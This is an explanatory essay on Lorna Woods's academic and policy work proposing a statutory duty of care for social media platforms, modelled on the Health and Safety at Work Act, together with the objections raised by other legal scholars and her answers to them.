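# Lorna Woods's academic scholarship on the online duty of care

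## What has Lorna Woods written, and what is a statutory duty of care?

A statutory duty of care is a general duty, set by an Act of Parliament, to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. British employers have had one since the 1970s. Lorna Woods, an internet lawyer at the University of Essex, has argued since 2018 that social media companies should have one too, enforced by a regulator. Her central claim is that operators create risks through how they design their platforms, so the law should regulate the service rather than individual posts.

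Woods started out as a solicitor in a technology, media and telecommunications practice in the City of London and is now an emeritus professor at Essex Law School. Her University of Essex profile, *Prof Lorna Woods*, lists three decades of work on broadcasting, EU law, surveillance and freedom of expression. She therefore came to social media from industries that already had regulators, and she looked to those industries for a model.

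### Her writing on the duty

Four of her journal articles deal with the duty or the statute that followed. "The duty of care in the Online Harms White Paper" appeared in the *Journal of Media Law* in 2019 (volume 11, pages 6 to 17). In 2021 she and Bernd Holznagel compared duties of care in England and Germany in the German journal *Juristenzeitung*. Two later articles in the *Journal of Media Law* concern the Online Safety Act, the UK statute of October 2023 that regulates user-to-user and search services. She wrote the one on pornography with Clare McGlynn and Alexandros Antoniou (2024) and the one on advertising with Antoniou (2026).

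Woods lays out the model itself in her book chapters. "Introducing the Systems Approach and the Statutory Duty of Care" came out in 2021 in the collection *Perspectives on Platform Regulation*, which also includes her chapter on the UK's approach to digital platforms. That year, she and William Perrin, a former government adviser, contributed "Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care" to *Regulating Big Tech*. A chapter on minimising harm to children and young people followed in 2024.

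Woods's policy papers are separate from her academic writing, which draws on them. The main one is *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019), a project report for the charitable foundation Carnegie UK Trust. Woods followed it with *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* in December 2019 and, in 2022, a paper with McGlynn on pornography and the Online Safety Bill.

Woods and Perrin began the duty of care project unpaid, and Carnegie UK, where Perrin was a trustee, later bought out some of Woods's university time. Carnegie gave grants for the project from 2018 to 2023, some expressly for "policy and advocacy activity". In 2024 Reset Tech Action paid for Woods's legal support to a network working on how the Online Safety Act takes effect. In several of these works Woods is explaining a proposal that she was also pressing on ministers, though none of this counts against the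 argument.

### From blog posts to an Act

In 2016 Woods and Perrin helped the MP Anna Turley with a private member's bill on malicious communications, prompted by the abuse of women in public life. The government's Green Paper of October 2017 listed many online harms but did not settle on a remedy. In January 2018 the two offered Carnegie a series of blog posts on what the remedy might be. The posts appeared early that year, followed by a substantial revision in January 2019 and the report of April 2019, which combined this work. The model they developed is the Carnegie proposal.

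On 8 April 2019 the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed a duty of care on internet companies. The White Paper took up elements of Woods and Perrin's work, according to the University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019). By June, Woods, Perrin and their colleague Maeve Walsh were asking ministers to define the duty better and objecting to an approach that looked reactive, according to the university's *Social Media Duty of Care team reply to government White Paper* (2019). A bill reached Parliament in 2022, and the Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023.

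Essex, Woods's employer, gives her generous credit for the Act, as employers tend to. An outside source, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), compares the British and EU regimes and traces the Act's initial form to Woods and Perrin. It also notes that the draft they wrote with Walsh had 20 sections, while the Act has 241 sections and 17 schedules.

### Publisher or carrier

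When Woods took up the subject, a platform's responsibility for what its users posted depended on intermediary immunity. Under this rule, a neutral host is not liable for users' unlawful content unless it becomes aware of the content and fails to remove it promptly. The rule came from the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the UK kept it after Brexit. Article 12 covered the "mere conduit", a company that passes information along unaltered. Article 13 covered caching, the temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery. Article 14 covered hosting, and social media companies would most likely rely on it. The EU's Court of Justice tested a host's awareness by asking whether a "diligent economic operator" would have spotted the illegality.

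These articles draw on an older distinction in media law, which holds newspapers responsible for what they print but not telephone companies for what callers say. Woods thinks the distinction still works for cables and other purely technical services. Social media fits neither category. The operator ranks and recommends posts, so it largely decides what each user sees, which is more than a carrier does. But it does not write or commission the posts, and because software does most of the sorting, it is debatable whether the operator "knows" about any of them.

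One response is to remove platforms' immunity and treat them as publishers. Woods resists this, partly because it would make operators answer for other people's speech as though it were their own. It would also be difficult in practice, because users upload too much, too fast, for anyone to consider each item, and automated filters have their own problems. Whether a remark is acceptable also depends on who is speaking to whom, and groups within a single country will disagree about it.

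Woods therefore directs the law at how a platform functions rather than at the information it stores. She and Perrin point out that the immunity covers only liability "for the information stored", and that even under the directive a court could issue an injunction against a host. So a government could keep the immunity and still regulate how platforms function. The directive's preamble also allowed national duties of care to detect and prevent some illegal activities. Article 15 forbade states to require general monitoring of users, and Woods and Perrin concede that it was unclear exactly where a specific duty to look became a general one. They argue that measures to prevent harmful activity in the first place would probably be allowed.

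She prefers an analogy with physical places. The owner of a pub or a sandwich shop is not generally liable for what customers say to each other, but has some responsibility for the safety of the premises. British law already has well-developed ways of imposing that kind of responsibility.

### What negligence can and cannot do

The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence, the court-made law under which an injured person can sue someone who failed to take reasonable care. Woods and Perrin set out four things the claimant has to establish:

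1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to avoid this kind of injury.
2. The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care.
3. That failure caused the damage.
4. The damage was not too remote or unforeseeable.

Judges developed these rules case by case, and the injured person enforces them. The aim is compensation, so people normally can't bring a claim until somebody has been hurt.

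Negligence has some gaps when applied to harm on social media. The courts hesitate to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, which excludes much of the harm online abuse causes. They rarely hold a defendant liable for what a third party did, and on social media a third party nearly always does the direct harm. The company and the victim may also have no close relationship. For example, a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her may never have signed up to the service. Finally, a single claimant has far less money and information than a large platform.

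Parliament can fill such gaps by writing the duty itself, specifying who owes it, who benefits from it and which kinds of harm count. It also has to choose who enforces the duty, and its choices have varied. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires whoever controls land or buildings to take reasonable care for visitors' safety, but no regulator enforces that duty, so an injured visitor has to go to court. Under the statute that Woods takes as her model, a regulator enforces the general duties and the victim cannot sue for their breach.

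### The Health and Safety at Work Act

That statute is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the "health, safety and welfare at work" of all employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 2(2) lists particular matters, such as safe machinery, training and supervision, without narrowing the general duty. Section 2(3) requires employers to write a safety policy and revise it as needed. Woods sees this requirement as the beginnings of a formal system of prevention. Section 3(1) requires employers to run their businesses so that other people whom the work may affect are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable.

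What the duty requires depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonably practicable". The accepted meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a precaution out only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its staff two deliberately easy examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. The test favours safety, since a precaution can be compulsory even when it costs more than it is worth in money terms. Even so, HSE accepts that some accidents will happen at workplaces that comply fully.

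Woods is less exact about how much care she wants from platforms. The 2019 report borrows the "reasonably practicable" formula for its draft duty. Her 2021 chapter describes a threshold similar to the one in negligence, requiring reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The two standards may differ, because the first, a test of gross disproportion, could require precautions that an ordinary test of reasonableness would not.

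The Act appeals to Woods because it applies to almost every employer in the country, from offices to chemical plants, and generally does not prescribe what each must do. Only a few high-risk activities have their own regulations. Each employer assesses the risks of its own premises and chooses the precautions, subject to the regulator's guidance. When hazards change or research reveals new ones, the duty covers them without new legislation. Woods expects detailed rules, such as a ban on anonymous accounts, to encourage box-ticking instead.

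HSE inspectors can enforce these duties by giving advice, serving an improvement notice that requires the employer to put something right, or serving a prohibition notice that stops a dangerous activity. Prosecution is the last resort. According to HSE's *Health and safety law (criminal law)*, exposing people to a risk is enough for an offence, even if nobody is harmed. Section 47 of the Act rules out civil claims for breach of the general duties but preserves any claim that exists independently, such as one in negligence.

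Woods refers readers to her 2019 article in the *Journal of Media Law* for the history of the statutory duty and how it differs from negligence. The 2021 chapter briefly compares the two.

Suppose forklift trucks and people on foot share a warehouse aisle. Staff have reported several near misses, but the manager keeps putting off installing a barrier that would cost a few thousand pounds.

An HSE inspector can act at this stage. A truck could crush someone's leg or kill them, the barrier is cheap, and the employer would struggle to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The inspector might serve an improvement notice requiring a separate walkway by a certain date. If the trucks are reversing blind through a crowd, the inspector could stop them at once with a prohibition notice. Some of the people on foot are delivery drivers from another firm, but section 3(1) covers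 them too.

Suppose the barrier never goes up and a truck breaks a worker's leg. She can sue in negligence. Her employer already owes her a duty of care, so her lawyers will focus on showing that a reasonable employer would have separated the trucks from the walkers, that this would have prevented the accident, and that a broken leg was a foreseeable result. If she wins, the court awards damages, which the employer's compulsory insurance should cover. HSE has no role in her claim, as its *Health and safety at work* explains. HSE may still prosecute the employer over the accident, but a conviction would not itself compensate her.

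If she had jumped clear and gone home only shaken, she would have had no claim worth taking to court, but the inspector's case would have been just as strong because it concerns the aisle rather than what happened to her in it.

Woods applies this distinction between a risky environment and an individual injury to social media. The platform's systems correspond to the aisle, and a particular post or act of abuse corresponds to the accident. A regulator could then act on a badly designed service before anyone had identified a victim, and one vile post would not by itself prove that the operator had broken its duty.

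The Carnegie proposal, though, gives individuals no right to sue for breach of the duty or to complain to the regulator, although designated bodies could bring a "super-complaint" about a company's failings. The warehouse worker can do without these rights because the law of negligence already protects her well, but someone hounded by strangers on a platform would have to rely on the court-made law whose gaps led Woods and Perrin to propose a statute.

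## Why does Woods treat platform design as a source of foreseeable harm, and what would the duty require?

If a platform's systems correspond to the warehouse aisle, Woods still has to show that those systems are dangerous and that the operator made them so. In her chapter of Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues' *Perspectives on Platform Regulation* (2021), she considers the objection that the harm comes from posts, which users write. She answers that the platform builds the place where the posts appear.

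### From managed spaces to risk creators

In *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, Perrin and Woods (2018) first compared a social network to a physical place such as an office, a bar or a theme park. Woods noted in a post for the International Institute of Communications, *Platforms Are Public Spaces, So Let's Treat Them Like One* (2019), that each place has its own expectations of behaviour. A general service open to children should tolerate very little harmful behaviour, much as a family theme park does, while a forum for football fans could allow rough talk, within the law.

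The comparison is imperfect, but the difference supports Woods's argument. A landlord works with walls, closing time and customers who can see each other's faces. Few of those constraints exist online, so the operator decides what replaces them. Woods and Perrin draw on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued that computer code works like architecture because it permits some actions, makes others easy and rules some out. They claim that code nudges people, whether or not the programmer intended it, not that it determines what they do.

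Design is therefore not neutral, and in Woods's account companies have mostly designed for revenue, by keeping people active, collecting data about them and selling advertising. A user may take a "like" as a small sign of appreciation, in place of a nod or a smile, but it also gives the company a piece of data, and enough of those reveal more about the user than the user may realise. Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, recalled in 2017 that the thinking behind the early applications was "How do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible?" Woods also cites anthropological research suggesting that people who write recommendation software see their job as "hooking" users.

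She then describes harms that researchers have linked to these choices. People are less inhibited online than face to face, and a platform could compensate by reminding them that they are talking to other humans. Users who watch how many likes they get learn to post whatever provokes a response. Software that promotes engaging material may favour shocking and extreme content, including conspiracy theories. Woods words most of this cautiously. For example, she says that lies spread faster than the truth, but adds that whether anyone believes them is a separate question.

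Finally, Woods argues that because operators choose the features, a law about features holds them responsible for their own conduct, while users remain responsible for theirs. She writes that "the designers are the risk-creators" and are therefore best placed to manage the risks. Her footnote cites the Robens Report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the inquiry behind the Health and Safety at Work Act.

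Lord Robens and his committee placed the primary responsibility for workplace accidents more broadly, on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Employees shared it, and the 1974 Act gave them duties of their own. Woods uses only the first half of that phrase, and her proposal gives users no matching duty. She and Perrin have a good reason not to give victims a duty, since a person under attack should not have to master complicated settings and then pursue a company that shows no interest. That reason does not cover the attacker, who creates a risk just as the designer does. Woods's argument can still allow for several risk creators, provided the operator is one of them and has more power than the others to change the conditions.

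The committee also complained that there was too much law. It counted nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations and wanted industry to do more for itself, whereas Woods was writing about an industry that had already largely regulated itself. But the practical case for making companies look for their own hazards applies to platforms too. According to Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, Lord Avebury told the House of Lords in 1973 that the Chief Inspector of Factories had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories. No regulator could check every change to a large platform's software either.

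### Does design cause the harm?

Woods's argument depends on design changing what people do, and changing it for the worse. The largest experiment she mentions tested Facebook's "I voted" button. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe a randomised trial of voting messages that they ran on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. They matched about 6 million of these users to public voting records and estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 through their close friends. Woods stresses the social part of the design, which showed users the faces of friends who had already clicked the button.

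Several of the same researchers repeated the trial at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) separately tested a banner above the news feed, with a button for telling friends "I'm a voter", and stories in the feed about friends who had pressed it. Some users got both, some got one and a small group got neither. Among 15 million users whom the researchers could match to voting records, turnout was 74.08% for those assigned both features and 73.91% for those assigned neither, a gap that could have been chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They estimated a total of about 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them from close friends of people who had received the message.

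Facebook changed a box on a web page, and a very large number of people acted differently offline as a result. This strongly supports the claim that design is not neutral, but it is not evidence of harm, since most people think voting is good. The trial also shows that such effects are hard to detect. Finding a difference of a quarter of a percentage point required Facebook's cooperation and millions of voting records, and outside researchers normally have neither.

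*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) describes a newer experiment with the same limit. It tested voting reminders in a simulated version of Facebook, with 267 people in each group. The number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131 in the group that saw the reminders, and from 44 to 50 in the control group. The researchers also asked whether people intended to vote, but people who say they will vote may not do so, and we can learn little from reminders about how feed ranking affects people.

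A 2021 *Nature* article by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which Woods also cites, comes closer to showing harm. They argued that shifting people's attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online. Woods infers that people may share false stories partly because platforms nudge them to respond and distract them from asking whether a story is true. If so, a small change to the interface could reduce the spread of falsehoods. But sharing a false story leads to harm only if somebody believes it or suffers from it. Some of the research she cites on narrow news diets attributes part of the problem to users' own choices, and some to recommendation software that uses its own results as input.

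Woods and Perrin conceded in 2019 that most of the research could show at best a correlation between social media use and harm. They said this was partly because companies may update their software more than once a day, outsiders can't see most of the changes, and a long-term trial is nearly impossible without the company's help. They turned to the precautionary principle, as a British government group on risk had defined it in 2002. Under that definition, a government may act when there is "good reason to believe that harmful effects may occur" but too much uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence. This is milder than a ban because a business can carry on while it manages the possible danger.

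In her February 2019 post, Woods asked service providers to adopt the precautionary principle. By April, she and Perrin had instead assigned it to the regulator, which would use it to decide which harms count, and had based companies' own obligations on what is reasonable and foreseeable. The later version is easier to defend. Precaution can justify passing a law on incomplete evidence, but it would be harsh to penalise a company for missing a danger that researchers had not yet established.

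Causation is also much less of a problem for some harms than for others. If strangers have already used a messaging feature to approach children, the operator can foresee that they will do it again without running a controlled trial. It is far harder to tell whether a feed's ranking makes teenagers depressed. Woods's proposal covers both kinds of harm, but her argument is strongest for the first.

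### Whom and what the duty would cover

Woods and Perrin (2021), in *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care*, call their model systems-based regulation. Woods's own chapter explains that "system" refers both to the service (its software and business model) and to the procedure the operator must have for assessing and dealing with the service's risks. A company could fail by running a dangerous service or by never checking whether its service was dangerous.

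The duty would apply to services on which people communicate with each other and display their own material to the public or to a large group. It would exclude the press and broadcasters, which have their own regimes, and private one-to-one messages. It would cover large messaging groups, because a conversation that hundreds of strangers can join is not really private. In 2019 Woods and Perrin left open whether the duty should cover search engines, and Woods's chapter excludes them.

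Woods and Perrin first proposed a duty only to users, then extended it to non-users with somewhat weaker protection. Under the draft wording, so far as is reasonably practicable, users should be "free from harm arising from its operation or use", while non-users should be "not appreciably harmed". They took this distinction from their reading of the 1974 Act.

Parliament would name the kinds of harm in broad terms and the regulator would fill in the detail. Woods wants the statute to define harm by its effect on the victim, whether or not the speech is criminal, because criminal law barely covers the platform's role. The 2019 list includes threats, economic harm, emotional harm and harm to young people. Emotional harm would count even if it fell short of psychiatric illness, for instance when many people abuse one person or when a company deliberately makes a service addictive. The list also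 includes harms to national security, justice and democracy. These fit a victim-based test less well, since disinformation about an election may damage a country without harming any particular person. One of the main disputes about the proposal is how precise such categories need to be.

Ignorance of a foreseeable harm would not excuse an operator that had refused to look for it, but the regulator would have to judge operators without hindsight. What counts as reasonable would depend on factors such as the size and type of the user base, and a small start-up could concentrate on the obvious dangers. The number of removals would not determine whether an operator had met its duty, although Woods accepts that an operator whose platform is full of problems is less likely to have met it.

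### Where an operator could intervene

Woods identifies three points at which an operator can reduce risk before it considers removing anything. The first is where people join and create material, which includes sign-up checks, ways of finding others and tools such as image filters. The second is distribution, through hashtags, recommendations and news feeds. The third is where other people receive the material and can share it, approve of it, mute it or block the sender. Changes at these points often leave the speech in place, so they may intrude less on free expression than removal does.

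Advertising is also part of the service, so an operator should ask who its advertisers are, which groups it lets them target and whether very precise targeting is itself a risk. Removal comes last and requires a complaints system that is accessible, fair and quick. Complaints also help the operator notice design faults, including a complaints process that serves some groups worse than others.

In a risk assessment, the operator first identifies hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm. It judges how likely each one is and how severe the results would be, taking account of human rights, and then decides whether to drop the feature, change it or add a safeguard. It must do this before introducing a feature, before significantly changing one (with a new ranking algorithm, for example) and whenever it learns of a new hazard. Afterwards it checks whether the safeguards work.

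Woods and Perrin call the repeated process a harm reduction cycle. In the 2019 version, the regulator consults on a template for measuring harm. Each company measures harm on its own service, by sampling rather than monitoring everyone, and publishes the results. It then publishes a plan to reduce the harm, hears from users and victims, carries out the plan and measures again. If harm has not fallen, the company has to plan again, and the regulator may conclude that it is in breach.

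### One feature through the cycle

Suppose a video app popular with teenagers plans a feed called Rising, which will show every user the posts getting replies fastest. The figures and scoring scale in this example are made up, because Woods asks for judgements of likelihood and severity but doesn't prescribe numbers.

Before launch, the staff ask two questions Woods recommends to all designers: what happens when this scales, and what happens when bad people get hold of it? They identify three hazards and score each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

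| Hazard (invented) | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers pile abuse on the person who posted | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Children copy a dangerous stunt | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| An intimate video of a non-user spreads | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The first likelihood score comes from a small trial. Of 10,000 posts that appeared in Rising, 40 drew at least 50 abusive replies in a day, compared with 5 of 10,000 similar posts outside it. The company plans to promote 100,000 posts a month, so it can now foresee about 400 of these pile-ons a month, compared with about 50 without promotion.

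The company makes a change at each of the three points. Teenagers' posts stay out of Rising unless they opt in. The ranking stops counting replies from accounts that have no connection with the poster. Anyone in the feed can turn off strangers' replies with one tap. In a second trial, there are 10 pile-ons per 10,000 posts, or about 100 a month.

To deal with the stunts, the software doesn't show fast-spreading challenges to under-18s until a moderator has looked at them. The intimate video scores lowest, but multiplying the numbers makes a rare and devastating event look minor, so the company sets up a fast complaints route that people without an account can use. It also considers free expression. Every post stays up, but a campaigner whose support comes mostly from strangers will now reach fewer people, and the company records why it thinks the trade-off is fair.

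That leaves about 50 more pile-ons a month than if Rising did not exist. Woods doesn't demand perfection, so the company may be entitled to launch. But if ranking posts by how many people save them would remove most of the extra abuse and reduce viewing time only slightly, the regulator could fairly ask why the company had not done that.

Three months after launch, sampling shows 160 pile-ons a month. Organised groups have learned to connect with their targets first, so that their replies count. This new hazard requires a new assessment. The company stops counting replies from connections less than a week old, and the next sample shows 90.

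Woods's two accounts of the duty could treat the bad quarter differently. Under the 2019 cycle, a rise in measured harm is a reason to suspect a breach. In her 2021 chapter, liability depends on how well the operator engages with assessment and mitigation, so this company's prompt response would help it. The second approach is fairer to a company facing determined abusers, but it is also easier to satisfy with good paperwork, which is presumably why Woods still wants the regulator to look at results. A company that saw the first trial's results and launched Rising unchanged would probably be in breach under either account.

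### The regulator and its sanctions

The regulator would enforce the duty and encourage good practice through codes. Woods insists that it be independent of government and industry, because its decisions would affect speech. She and Perrin, who as a civil servant had helped to create Ofcom, proposed giving the work to Ofcom. A new body would have taken years to set up, and Ofcom already knew how to regulate communications companies. The companies would fund the regulator.

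The 2018 version would also have let individuals sue a platform if they could show a systemic failing. Woods and Perrin had dropped this by April 2019. They argued that very few people could afford such a case without legal aid, and that those who could might add a claim about systems to a grievance about one post.

Most of the proposed sanctions are meant to get a company to improve. The regulator could serve notices and accept binding promises before it fined anyone. Fines could reach €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The regulator could also order a company to display its offence on the screen that users see most. Woods and Perrin cite a study of British financial firms in which the damage to reputation was nine times the impact of the fine. Reputational damage might hurt a dominant platform less, since users who want to stay in touch with friends can't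 easily leave.

Woods is less sure how to deal with a company that defies the regulator altogether. Imprisoning directors or blocking the service would raise serious questions of free expression, and blocking would also silence every user who had done nothing wrong. She suggests a possible middle course, based on a provision of the Digital Economy Act 2017 that was not in force when she wrote. The regulator could notify payment companies and others that deal with the platform, so that they could consider withdrawing their services. Woods recognises that involving private businesses in enforcement is a drawback, but points out that cinemas have also enforced film age ratings.

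## What do other legal scholars object to, and how does Woods answer?

Most of Woods's critics agree that social media companies should do more about harm, but they doubt that a duty first written for machinery and floors suits companies whose business is speech. Some are academics, but one of the earliest and most thorough was a practising lawyer.

### What offline duties cover

Graham Smith, a solicitor who writes the Cyberleagle blog on internet law, examined the comparison with bars and theme parks in a 2018 post that Inforrm, a media law blog, republished. He accepts that a platform resembles a physical place in that people meet there and may come into conflict. But he argues that an occupier's duty to visitors covers personal injury and damage to property, and concerns what people do on the premises, not what they say. A theme park has to maintain its rides, but it has no duty to check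 what visitors say to each other.

An occupier also seldom has to stop one visitor from hurting another, and Smith found only narrow exceptions. In *Everett v Comojo*, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, because nothing had suggested that the man would turn violent. A club where people had brought in weapons before might have to search guests at the door. In *Cunningham v Reading Football Club*, visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off dilapidated terraces and injured a policeman with them. The club was liable because fans had done the same thing there less than four months earlier and the club had done nothing to make it harder.

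Compared with these cases, the list of harms that Perrin and Woods proposed in 2018 looks very wide. Smith adds that even the Health and Safety at Work Act gives their proposal less support than it needs, because the Act protects the "welfare" only of employees, and a platform's users are more like non-employees.

He also argues that words don't injure people the way concrete does, because their effect depends on who reads them. In *Rhodes v OPO*, the Court of Appeal had blocked parts of a memoir of childhood abuse because it thought reading them might cause the author's own child psychiatric harm. The Supreme Court allowed publication, stressing the author's right to choose his words and the public's interest in reading them. A platform under a duty of care would have to predict such effects on people it knows nothing about. Smith argues that applying the precautionary principle to speech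 amounts to prior restraint, the suppression of speech before an independent tribunal has judged the complaint.

Woods and Perrin turned to Parliament partly because the law of negligence does not cover most emotional harm. Smith replies that this assumes a duty of care should cover emotional harm at all, which is the point in dispute.

Smith is right that the analogy cannot settle which harms should count. But Woods can use the 1974 Act as a model for managing risk and still leave the choice of risks to Parliament. Smith's football case also supports her argument more than he acknowledges. The club was liable for injuries from concrete thrown by fans because its defective terrace supplied the pieces. A messaging tool that lets adults contact unknown children has a similar defect, and Smith agrees that grooming is a safety matter. Her argument is weaker the more the harm depends on what a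 lawful post says.

### How vague can the duty be?

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, called the duty "an empty concept". In *Duty of care*, the group accepts that such a duty could be based on evidence and keep measures proportionate, but objects that the duty concentrates on risk and neglects process. Whatever a platform does to reduce risk also regulates its users, and a duty of care does not by itself require anyone to track the effect on free expression. Users often complain about posts that are offensive but not risky, or about posts that the platform removed by mistake, and the duty would probably address neither problem.

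The group then argues that a sensible, narrow duty would disappoint many of the people demanding action, while a duty with a low threshold would soon look like large-scale censorship. The group would rather require the big platforms to submit all their content decisions to a self-regulator independent of both government and the companies.

Perrin and Woods argued in 2018 for a general duty because social media services are too varied and change too fast for detailed rules. Woods's later chapter in Bayer and colleagues moves closer to the campaigners' position. She suggests that Parliament could attach specific obligations to the general duty, such as an effective complaints system and transparency on particular issues, and that the risk assessment would have to consider human rights. With those additions, the duty would address much of the complaint about process.

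The dilemma about the threshold is harder to resolve. In *Technology and Regulation*, Leiser and Harbinja accept that a duty of care backed by sanctions works well in some settings, but argue that applying one to the harms in the government's White Paper could lead platforms to block lawful content that is only subjectively harmful. In *The Draft Online Safety Bill and the regulation of hate speech* (2022), Coe asks whether the threat of fines could make platforms censor more speech without necessarily catching hate speech. He draws on Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required large social networks to delete obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint.

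Woods expects a systems approach to produce less over-removal, since compliance would not be judged by deletions alone. But a platform with fewer bad posts still looks safer, so operators may be tempted to comply by deleting borderline posts if that costs less than redesigning a feed. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat careless removal as a failing too. Woods's proposal that operators report what they take down and why would give the regulator some basis for doing so.

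### Lawful and unlawful speech

Media policy scholar Damian Tambini (2019), in *The differentiated duty of care*, puts both illegal and harmful content within the regulator's remit but warns the regulator not to blur the distinction between them. Every company would follow a general code, derived from the regulator, for speech that clearly breaks the law. For other harmful content, a company or a whole sector would have a voluntary code reflecting its terms of service. The proposal is attractive because it would keep the state's power to compel close to what the law already forbids.

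Woods starts from the effect on the victim instead. Suppose 300 people each send a woman one rude but lawful message in an evening because a trending list showed them her name. A code for illegal speech would not cover the messages, and under a voluntary code, each might count as mild rudeness. A duty covering the service itself would apply to the trending list that prompted them.

Tambini's distinction matters more when the complaint is about one lawful post, because then the only thing to regulate is what somebody said. Woods draws a similar line at that stage, separating complaints under a platform's own standards, which the platform may interpret within the law, from the application of the general law. So she and Tambini disagree mainly about whether legality should shape the duty from the start or matter only when someone has to decide about a particular post.

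### Woods's answer from human rights law

Woods gave her fullest answer on speech in December 2019, in a paper for Carnegie UK Trust called *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. She asks whether human rights rule out a duty of care, and works from the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, unlike in American law, freedom of expression has explicit limits. A state may interfere with it if the interference passes three tests:

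1. It pursues a legitimate aim that the Convention lists, such as protecting health or the rights of others.
2. It is in accordance with the law, which must be clear enough for people to foresee how it applies to them.
3. It is necessary in a democratic society, which is largely a question of proportionality.

The Convention binds states rather than companies, so Woods distinguishes three levels of action. When the state acts, including through an independent regulator, the Convention applies. When the law requires a company to restrict somebody's rights, a court could attribute the restriction to the state. When a company restricts speech without being required to, the Convention does not automatically apply. A user would struggle to claim a right to use a particular platform, though Woods allows that this could change if there were no alternative.

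A duty of care is hard to classify because it obliges companies to act but lets them choose how. Woods says much may depend on the regulator's codes. This complicates the demand for precision. If the duty stays general, it is harder to hold the state responsible for any one restriction, but users may not be able to tell what the law requires. A detailed code makes the requirements clearer, but it also makes the state more clearly responsible for the result.

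Freedom of expression must also be balanced against other rights. The right to private life covers psychological integrity as well as privacy, and the UK Supreme Court gives neither this right nor freedom of expression automatic priority. The state must sometimes protect people from each other, so doing nothing about abuse can also violate rights. In a case about a man who tried to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter naked, the European Court of Human Rights required states to have an adequate legal framework against such acts. Woods notes that the court's reasoning on school bullying suggests that this obligation arises when the authorities should know of a risk to particular people, so it may not cover a whole group at risk. The case law helps her show that the Convention permits a duty of care, but not that it requires one.

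### Why a design change may restrict less than removal

The second half of the paper follows a post from its creation to its possible deletion. Woods finds it hard to see how removing like counts would intrude on speech. She calls any intrusion from removing the retweet button "insignificant", because users can still copy and paste. Instagram had introduced a prompt asking users to reconsider a hurtful comment, but they could still post it. It was also developing a tool that would show a bully's comments only to the bully unless the target approved them. Woods argues that nobody has a right to reach people who don't want to listen. She even suggests that slowing people down could help them form their own opinions, especially when the platform had been nudging them to react.

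Upload filters are more serious because they stop a post before anyone sees it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a social network could not be ordered to filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and without distinction. Woods thinks a filter that only matches known images of child abuse intrudes far less than one that analyses every post. She considers removal after publication less severe than an upload filter, since some process can take place before the removal. She thinks the regulator should oversee that process without deciding individual cases, and that both the poster and the complainant should be able to appeal.

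Woods's answer is hardest to defend on ranking. She says freedom of speech is not a right to maximum reach, and cites *ML and WW v Germany*, in which two men convicted of murder wanted a radio station to anonymise an old report on its website. They lost, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the balance might differ for a search engine, which only helps people find what others have published. Ranking can also reduce the spread of misinformation. Woods cites a press report that YouTube halved American views of it by favouring scientific claims with some evidence behind them. She says that steering users away from posts that fact-checkers have found inaccurate is viewpoint-neutral, and milder than removal because the posts stay up.

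Suppose a regulator's code advises large platforms to limit the spread of health misinformation. One company trains its software to demote posts resembling claims that fact-checkers have rejected. A nurse posts a truthful account of a rare reaction she had to a vaccine. Her post would normally reach 20,000 people, but the software wrongly demotes it, so only 200 see it, and the company doesn't tell her.

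The company chose the software, but it was following the code, so a court might well hold the state responsible. Protecting health is a legitimate aim, but "health misinformation" may be too loose to satisfy the second test. To satisfy the third, the company would have to explain why it could not instead have added a link to medical advice or limited how often anyone can forward any post.

Woods considers the right questions here, but she is too confident that demotion is mild. Unlike a limit on forwarding, which applies to every post, software that demotes doubtful claims about vaccines is not neutral about content, because it has to judge what each post says. For the 19,800 people who never see the nurse's account, the result is much the same as deletion, and Smith's point about the interests of readers applies to them. Demotion can also be harder to challenge, because the nurse can still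 see the post. The remedy is to notify users when their individual posts are demoted and give them the appeal rights that Woods wants for removals. Her formal conclusion allows this, since she says only that all these measures *could* be acceptable, depending on the context and the safeguards.

### What happens in ordinary lawsuits?

Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform liability, argues that a duty of care could change how ordinary lawsuits over individual posts turn out, even if the duty covered only illegal content. People would still bring those lawsuits after the duty took effect. In *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability* (2020), Keller discusses Woods and Perrin's influential version of the duty and has some sympathy for it. A regulator can consider everyone a rule affects, whereas a court normally hears only from the claimant and the platform.

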